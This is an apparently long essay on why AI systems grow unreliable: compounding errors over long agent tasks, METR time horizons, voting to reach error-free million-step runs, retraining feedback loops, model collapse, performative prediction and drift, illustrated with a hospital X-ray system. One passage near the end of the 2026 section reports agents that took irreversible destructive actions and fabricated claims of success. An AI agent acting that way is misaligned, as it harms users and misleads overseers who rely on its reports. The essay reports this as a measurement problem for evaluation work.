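Other steps are simply right or wrong, such as copying a patient's name. Suppose each step has a probability ε of being wrong and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − ε, the chance of getting two right is (1 − ε)(1 − ε), and for *n* steps

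chance of success = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. It falls below the hospital's 90% at the 11th step and reaches 50% at the 69th. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that work through long tasks, treats this exponential fall as the textbook picture but makes clear that it depends on errors being independent.

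One of the formula's three assumptions is that errors are independent, which matters because errors may instead cluster in a few runs. Suppose 1% of runs start with a misunderstanding that makes every step wrong, while the rest are flawless. Each step is then right 99% of the time, and 99% of runs succeed, whatever their length.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong. If 99 steps are right 99.9% of the time and one is right only half the time, the chance of success is 45%. Using the average error rate for all 100 steps would give 55%.

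Finally, the formula assumes that a run never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 10% chance per step of getting back on track once it is off. Over many steps, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, because at that level runs go off track as often as they return. Without recovery, it would fall towards zero.

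The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used the formula to argue against language models in a 2023 debate at New York University, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on those before it. LeCun argued that if each token has some chance of leading the answer away from every correct continuation, the chance that the answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. At a 0.1% error rate per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time.

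A wrong token does not necessarily make the final output wrong. For example, a model can write a wrong sum and correct it in the next line. The risk of error also varies between tokens, since many only complete a word or phrase that the earlier text has already determined.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept the formula as an illustration but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. The number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is

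*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − ε),

which is roughly proportional to 1/ε when ε is small. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a minor improvement, but it doubles the number of steps at even odds from 69 to 138. Raising it to 99.9% gives 693. LeCun's argument therefore needs more than the formula. It needs evidence that the error rate per token cannot become very small and that models cannot recover from mistakes.

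### When one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how errors could grow even faster in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose a system learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. It makes few mistakes in situations the driver encountered, but one mistake may take the car towards the edge of the road, where the driver never went. The system has no examples to follow there, so it may make a mistake at every remaining step.

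Suppose the system errs with probability ε in familiar situations and the drive lasts *T* steps. An error at the first step can lead to *T* mistakes, counting itself, an error at the second can lead to *T* − 1, and so on, for an expected total of about ε*T*²/2. Ross and Bagnell's general bound on the extra loss is ε*T*². With one error per 1,000 familiar situations and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if errors don't affect later steps and about 5 if each error makes every later step a mistake. The quadratic growth is a worst case, since a car that drifts slightly may well drift back.

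In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, a method for avoiding this problem. The system drives, the expert says what to do in the situations the system reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. The system learns how to recover, and under suitable conditions its mistakes grow only in proportion to *T*. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that even ordinary imitation does not need more data for longer tasks if the total payoff of a run stays within a fixed range and the set of possible strategies is not too complex. The 2010 result is therefore best read as a warning about unfamiliar situations and not as a general law of error growth.

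### Whether AI agents have a half-life

AI agents are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing and running code. The research organisation METR gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It then estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results on 170 tasks. An agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not already failed, it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Minutes here measure how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs. If the agent's 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), which has the same form as radioactive decay with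 half-life *h*. This is the formula for repeated steps, with minutes in place of steps.

On this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 25% of two-hour tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon, falling to about a seventh for 90% success, a seventieth for 99% and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter instead of a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He found that an exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, though he had not yet run a formal statistical comparison.

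People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would give 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the curve might have this shape because it combines people of different ability.

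In February 2026 he changed his mind about AI agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the results of fitting a more flexible Weibull curve, on which the chance of success is

exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ).

Here *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard rate falls (*k* < 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* > 1) as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Agents seemed to become less likely to fail the further they got into a task.

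Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this kind of curve cannot support that conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half 20%. At the first step, the average failure rate is 10.5%. By the 11th step, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is only 3%. The rate seems to fall even though it stays constant on every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao showed that, in a standard model of tasks with different difficulties, an overall *k* of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task *k* of 0.6 or more, including values above 1.

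Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent fails at random or consistently fails certain tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all attempts at tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard for it and the attempts are independent, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of attempts all had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

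Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. In METR's older data, the estimates indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, the same test, which compares attempts from separate batches, was possible for only five of the ten strongest models, and it indicated a rising rate for three of them. But when Zhao included only tasks that METR had actually timed people on, none of the ten models showed a rising rate.

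Even the positive results depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first half-hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes half an hour in total. If long tasks are harder from the start, success can drop steeply with length even if the hazard rate never rises during a task. METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, so distinguishing a rising hazard rate from tasks that are harder from the start usually requires data on what happened during the run.

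### Inside the run

Sinha and colleagues designed a test in which language models received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model only had to keep following an easy instruction, without planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about the 69th turn.

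To find out why accuracy falls over a long run, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. Because they controlled the history, this is good evidence that earlier errors caused later ones. Length affected larger models less, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer may be likely.

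Earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers had weakened the tendency to continue the pattern of wrong answers, or that the models reasoned afresh at each turn because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Deleting earlier turns helped models that did not reason. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

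Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers measured how many additions a model could complete in a turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six, while with reasoning GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 steps. These figures are for 2025 models on an artificial task, but they show how much the error rate in LeCun's argument can vary between models.

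Reasoning models can still be less accurate on the same steps when those steps begin a longer task. In Zhao's experiments, the models had to calculate a chain of numbers, multiplying each result by one listed digit and adding another. A pilot used 100 pairs of tasks, each with a 24-step task and a 48-step task that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B attempted each task eight times and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short tasks, but 573 of 800 at the long ones. In another experiment, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

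In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Errors on the extra steps cannot explain the difference, because those steps came later. Longer lists of digits in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect on both models. The error rate at a given step of this task therefore depends on the length of the whole task, so neither the prefix assumption nor the formula's single error rate holds here.

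Zhao also asked Qwen3-8B to do steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value. Its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. Restarting helped, as it did with the Patriot, but only because Zhao supplied the correct value. A wrong value would have carried the error forward.

Other evidence for a rising failure rate is harder to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' failure rate accelerates during long runs and gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step. Substituting 0.61 for 1 − ε in the usual formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives a 2% success rate for eight-step tasks, but the paper projects 42%. Its projections must use a different formula, so 0.61 is not a value for 1 − ε.

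### Correcting errors during the run

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) traces failed actions back through long runs and finds that invalid actions, the most common mistakes, mostly follow from an earlier error. One early mistake may therefore explain many later ones, and counting each error separately would exaggerate the number of distinct faults. Whether an agent recovers depends partly on the feedback it gets. Coding agents often fail to notice errors in their own reasoning but recover anyway, because their programs produce error messages and fail tests. Agents that operate a computer's screen and applications do notice that something is wrong, but they get less useful feedback and stay stuck.

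Another approach is to correct every step before the next one begins. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

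Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system sampled answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other, then passed that move and the resulting position to the next call. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

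The arithmetic explains why voting is so effective. If each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and there is only one rival answer, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 99.9%, a million-step run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors and have practically no chance of being perfect. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of choosing a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9%. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

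Voting on single steps matters because two complete answers would seldom match if each vote covered a long series of moves. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would rise exponentially with the length of the series. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on running totals, each of which was the result of many additions.

Voting also fails if the votes share the same error. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice, independently, on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 to about one in ten when answers passed about 700 tokens. The system therefore threw away answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, which reduced the number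 of shared errors.

The experiment shows that a fallible language model does not inevitably fail on long tasks, but not that the method works on every task. The researchers supplied the strategy, divided the work into tiny steps in advance, and could compare answers by exact match. The model also had to be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

The hospital could not count on the same benefit from voting. If its system's errors were independent each time it read an X-ray, requiring a three-vote lead would raise its accuracy from 95% to over 99.98%. But if the model misses a fracture because it is too faint, it will probably miss it again on the next reading, so the votes would mostly repeat the same mistake. A second image from another angle or a radiologist's reading would be a better check.

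### Long tasks in 2026

Agents now complete much longer tasks than when Ord proposed the half-life. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that METR's estimated 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

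The uncertainty is large because the best agents now solve most of METR's tasks, and few of the tasks are very long. METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

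The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

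The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the hazard rate per human minute cannot be exactly constant.

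The 50% horizon is the wrong figure for judging whether a belief is justified, because a process that fails half the time is below any plausible reliability threshold. Someone who wants 90% success, as the hospital does, has to extrapolate. From a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard rate gives 90% success on tasks of about 1 hour 50 minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives about half an hour. For 99% success, the figures are about 10 minutes and less than 40 seconds. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", since the data do not show which curve to use.

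Success rates can also conceal errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes runs that counted as solved although the agent had taken destructive actions it could not undo, and others in which agents had fabricated their success. In such cases the final score is wrong, and using it to estimate the agent's reliability carries the error into that estimate.

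## Errors that return through data and decisions

An AI agent's mistakes often end with the run, and restarting the Patriot's clock cleared its error. Errors last longer if they enter the data that developers use to train the next version of a system. Suppose the hospital retrains its X-ray system every year on the past year's X-rays, using the readings in patients' files as the right answers. Wherever a doctor accepted a wrong reading, the file contains that reading, and the new version learns it as correct.

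Errors of this kind lower a system's propensity, as Ferrario and colleagues literally claim in their remark. Predictions can return to a system by three routes. A prediction, or a human decision it influenced, can become a training label, an answer that a model learns to reproduce. Generated text or images can enter the training data of later models. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that people later compare it with.

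### How much error a new version inherits

Suppose that each new version of the X-ray system makes fresh errors on 2% of X-rays and also inherits a share *b* of the previous version's errors. If *e*ₜ is the error rate after *t* rounds of retraining, then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = 2% + *b* × *e*ₜ.

If *b* is below 1, the error rate settles at 2%/(1 − *b*), just as the total error stays bounded in a single run that keeps only a fraction of its earlier error. The rate settles at 4% when *b* = 0.5 and at 20% when *b* = 0.9. At *b* = 1 no error disappears, so the rate rises by two percentage points every round. The table starts from the hospital's 5% error rate at launch.

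| Share inherited (*b*) | Launch | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 6% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 10.2% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 13% | Never |

In this model, errors grow without bound only if each version inherits all of the previous version's errors. But the system can be unreliable even when errors are bounded. If *b* is above 0.8, the error rate settles above the 10% that the hospital allows, and at 0.9 it passes 10% in the fourth round. If *b* is below 0.6, retraining makes the system more accurate than it was at launch.

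The hospital has some control over *b*. Suppose 90% of the new labels come from the system's own readings, doctors leave 80% of its errors uncorrected, and the new version reproduces every wrong label. Then *b* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the error rate settles at about 7.1%. If doctors corrected half of the errors, *b* would be 0.45 and the rate would settle at about 3.6%.

The model holds *b* constant, although doctors may check less as they come to trust the system, or more once its mistakes become obvious. A new version might also apply one wrong label to many similar images, which would push *b* above 1. The model holds fresh errors at 2%, although more training data might reduce them. It also treats all errors alike and assumes that only errors spoil the labels.

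### Predictions that become labels

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a feedback loop in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The recorded death makes the prediction look correct, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

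The researchers simulated this loop using the records of 31,269 past stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients had died. They trained models to predict death, changed "survived" to "died" for survivors whom a model had predicted would die, and retrained on the altered records. At first, the models wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. When the simulated doctors always believed the model, that share grew with each update. A model trained on data from the 1990s and never updated did better than one updated through the loop, but worse than one updated on unaltered records.

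In one experiment, a common measure called the AUC stayed level while false alarms rose. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It did not reflect the damage because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even though the cut-off for predicting death had shifted.

The rise was slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, as expected with a lower *b*. Keeping the original training data also helped. Retraining on only the past year's records, which earlier research had recommended for adapting to a new records system, was among the worst policies. The best remedy Adam and colleagues tried was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had predicted would die. This also discards many correct labels, but it came closest to removing exactly the false ones.

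In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) added data on incomes and credit risk, and mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. They found that frequent retraining did no more harm than occasional retraining if developers kept all the old data, but it did more harm if they kept only a moving window of recent data, because altered labels soon made up a larger share of the window.

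The follow-up also shows why it matters which errors people correct. One model started with a 20% false-alarm rate, and simulated users corrected half of its false alarms at random. Another started at 10% with no corrections. Both put about the same number of wrong labels into the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated less. Random correction removed some false alarms that the model was confident about, while the second model's stricter cut-off had removed only borderline ones. Under the inheritance model, the two cases would be the same.

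Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, where doctors don't see its predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial cannot reveal this problem, because hidden predictions don't affect the labels. Wrong labels are also hard to find afterwards. On the credit data, none of the three methods they compared for finding them did better than chance.

Learning from its own predictions can sometimes improve a model. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) describes models that retrained themselves on carefully selected predictions of their own and generally did better on new data than models that never updated. Choosing which predictions to reuse keeps *b* low, and the extra data can reduce fresh errors.

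A system can become more accurate overall while one of its errors spreads. In an experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier's training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, and the classifier itself labelled either 50% or 80% of the new images. Its average accuracy rose by 2.4% when it labelled 50% of them and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%. But its bias towards answering "dog" also grew, and it grew faster when the classifier labelled more of the images.

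### Generated data in training sets

A generative model, which produces text or images, can pass on its errors when its output ends up in a later model's training data, for example because developers collect text from the web. This can happen even if no one uses the output as a label. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the gradual decline that can follow. Early on, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

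Rare cases can vanish by chance alone. Suppose a hospital trains an image generator on 1,000 X-rays, one of which shows an unusual fracture, and then trains a second generator on 1,000 images from the first. Even if the first generator produces every kind of X-ray at the right rate, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of its 1,000 images shows the fracture. The second generator then has no example of the fracture to learn from, and neither does any later generator in the chain. Shumailov and colleagues consider this sampling error the main cause of collapse. Two other causes are models that cannot represent the data exactly and training methods that don't find the best fit.

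A system that learned from such images could fail on every unusual fracture with hardly any change in its truth ratio.

To test the effect on language, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new text of the same size, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. Later versions trained without any of the original text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by that amount, since it was 34 for the model trained on real text. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. In one example without this safeguard, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

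In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that most earlier experiments replaced the old data in each round, whereas in practice developers keep old data and add to it. They compared the two policies on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Replacing the data made the models worse with every round, but adding generated stories to the original ones left them as good as before or slightly better.

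They also proved a result for linear models, where each round fits a straight-line relationship to data from the previous fit. Let *C* be the first model's expected error, measured as a squared distance from the truth. After *n* rounds, the expected error is

- *C* × *n* if new data replace the old;
- *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100 times the original error and accumulation gives 1.63 times.

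Replacement corresponds to *b* = 1 in the inheritance model, with the same amount of new error in every round. Under accumulation, each model also keeps all the error of the one before, but the new error shrinks. The data from round *n* make up only 1/*n* of the total, so their noise adds only 1/*n*² to the squared error. The total can therefore stay bounded even if no error disappears, provided that new errors shrink fast enough. Generating more data in each round does not guarantee this. If round *n* uses *n* times as much data, all of it generated by the latest model, the new squared error shrinks only as 1/*n* and the total grows slowly without limit, reaching about 5.2 times the original after 100 rounds.

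Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error in models that generate faces still rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and that details such as glasses disappeared from the images. Bounded error can also be too high. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that so much generated data can accumulate that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data.

Later theory mostly supports keeping real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models collapse when generated data fully replace real data, but argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats collapse as inevitable with generated data alone and lists ways of mixing in real data to prevent or slow it.

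*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a less encouraging finding that a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is generated. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error rate that stops falling is still bounded. The dispute is partly about words, since some researchers use "collapse" for error that grows without limit and others use it for any lost improvement.

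All these experiments deliberately trained models on other models' output, and the language models were tiny by current standards. These results do not establish that a released model has collapsed. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and creative work, calls the published evidence on recent releases "mixed".

### Predictions that change what happens

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If an app forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers who believe the forecast may avoid the bridge, so the jam never forms and the forecast is wrong. Other predictions help cause the outcome they forecast.

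Suppose 4% of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher rates add half a percentage point of actual defaults for each point predicted. If the model predicts 4%, 6% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 6%, and 7% default. With repeated retraining, the forecasts and the actual default rate converge to 4%/(1 − 0.5), or 8%. The formula is the same as for inherited errors, but here the default rate grows while the forecast error shrinks toward zero.

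At 8%, the bank's model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so further retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions, roughly that outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. If each extra point of predicted risk added a full point of defaults, the bank's forecasts and defaults would both keep rising with each retraining. More recently, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved convergence for a broad class of methods that update continually, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant of retraining that takes smaller steps to avoid large jumps.

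A model can reach a stable point and still be bad. The bank's forecasts are now accurate, but twice as many borrowers default as would have at the lowest rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in some problems retraining settles at the worst point available.

In the simulated intensive care unit, a patient whom the model wrongly expects to die does die, because the prediction changes the patient's care. The prediction then counts as true and raises the model's truth ratio, which is awkward for reliabilism. The reliabilist's best answer is to distinguish two tasks. The model may be reliable at predicting who will die given the care that follows its prediction, but unreliable at predicting who would die even with treatment, which is what a doctor choosing that care needs to know.

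Correct predictions can also make later versions of a model less accurate. If a model correctly predicts that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by survival. The next version, trained on such records, learns to underestimate the danger of those symptoms. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems.

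In the first scenario, the researchers repeatedly retrained a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. They set it to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identified. Even when only one in 20 correct alerts prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, raising false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published study found that one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39%, depending on the conditions.

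Performance fluctuated widely between rounds, so the change after a single round may be partly noise. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when one alert in 20 prevented a death. It fell only a little further, to 0.41, when one in two did, although far more labels had changed. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly classified as safe died of neglect, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole loss. After one or two rounds, performance roughly stabilised, as it would in the inheritance model with *b* below 1.

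One model can also spoil the data for another. In the second scenario, hospitals used a model that predicts kidney injury, and Vaid and colleagues then trained a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths, so the new model learned from altered records. Its specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63 when one in 20 correct alerts had prevented an injury, and 0.54 when half had. In the third scenario, hospitals used both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other model's prediction out of date.

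In this simulation, accumulating successes, as well as errors, made a model less reliable. A hospital could therefore correct every wrong reading before retraining and still end up with a worse model. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Eskenazi reports that Vaid recommends hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then leave those patients out of later training data, but in the simulations this only partly reversed the decline.

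### Evidence from systems in use

The medical results so far come from simulations on old records. The closest thing to a field test is a study of CHARTwatch, a system that has warned doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts, asking clinicians about them and checking the patients' charts. They then used their findings to simulate retraining.

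The simulations that best matched CHARTwatch assumed that about one in ten correct alerts prevented the outcome. Each retraining then changed the AUC by less than 2%, much less than the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 that Vaid and colleagues found with half that rate of prevention. However, Colacci and colleagues report that the effect adds up over successive retrainings, whereas Vaid and colleagues saw it level off. In the CHARTwatch study, the influence on doctors and patients was real but the retraining was simulated, so the study doesn't show what happens when a hospital actually retrains its model.

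Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score it uses to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that when researchers developed the fourth version, general practitioners could already see scores from the third and might have acted on them. If they prevented admissions, similar patients would look safer in the new data than they really are. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) had shown in theory, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, that updating a score under these conditions makes it miscalibrated, so its predicted risks no longer match how often the outcome occurs.

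Some direct evidence comes from outside medicine. Adam and colleagues (2022) cite Malik's 2020 analysis of Zestimate, the model that the property website Zillow uses to estimate house prices. Malik found that the model amplified errors in prices, and in particular that its overestimates pushed prices up. The analysis looked back at past events, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than an experiment would be.

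Predictive policing is another common example. Police find more crime where they patrol more, and a model trained on their crime records sends them back to the same places. Adam and colleagues describe a 2018 mathematical model by Danielle Ensign and others in which two areas have slightly different amounts of crime. If the police count only the crimes they discover, all patrols eventually go to the area with slightly more. This result explains how the feedback could keep growing, but it does not document what happened in any city.

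A hospital cannot avoid these risks simply by never retraining its model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, using records from 2018 to 2023. Retraining the model twice a year raised its accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. The model was not used in those patients' care, so its predictions could not have altered the records used to train it.

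## Decline when the surroundings or the system change

A hospital that never retrained its X-ray system would keep the system's mistakes out of its training data, but the system could still become unreliable. The model would stay as it was at launch while the scanners, the patients or the definition of a fracture changed. Engineers might also alter the software around it. These changes would cause the decline, and the accumulating errors would be evidence of it.

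Such changes are called drift, whether they occur in a system's inputs, in how those inputs relate to the right answers, or in the system itself. Doctors often use a narrower term, dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) applies it when a system underperforms because the data it receives don't match the data its developers used. Dataset shift in this sense always does harm, but drift may not, so a hospital that notices drift still has to find out whether the truth ratio has changed.

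### Which changes make a system less reliable

When the hospital buys a new scanner, its images may be sharper or darker than those the model learned from, even though the patients' bones are the same. Suppose the system reads 95% of images from the old scanners correctly but only 80% of images from the new ones. Its overall accuracy drops below 90% once more than a third of the images come from new scanners. As the hospital replaced its machines, it would see overall accuracy decline slowly, although the system's accuracy on each kind of scanner never changed. If the system read images from both kinds of scanner equally accurately, its overall accuracy would stay at 95%.

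Some models depend on the scanner more than anyone intended. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a 2019 study of a model that detected hip fractures. The model received only X-ray images, but it had learned to infer the scanner's make and model and the date of the order from them, and it relied heavily on this information. When the researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects, the model did much worse. This shows why a change of scanner could make a model fail suddenly, though the study didn't follow a hospital through such a change.

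A software change did harm another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance fell abruptly when a new data management program began recording the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers restored the model's performance by adjusting the data input.

The condition itself can also become more or less common, as fractures do in an icy week. Let *p* be the share of X-rays that show a fracture, *s* the share of fractures the system finds, and *c* the share of unbroken bones it correctly clears. Then

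accuracy = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

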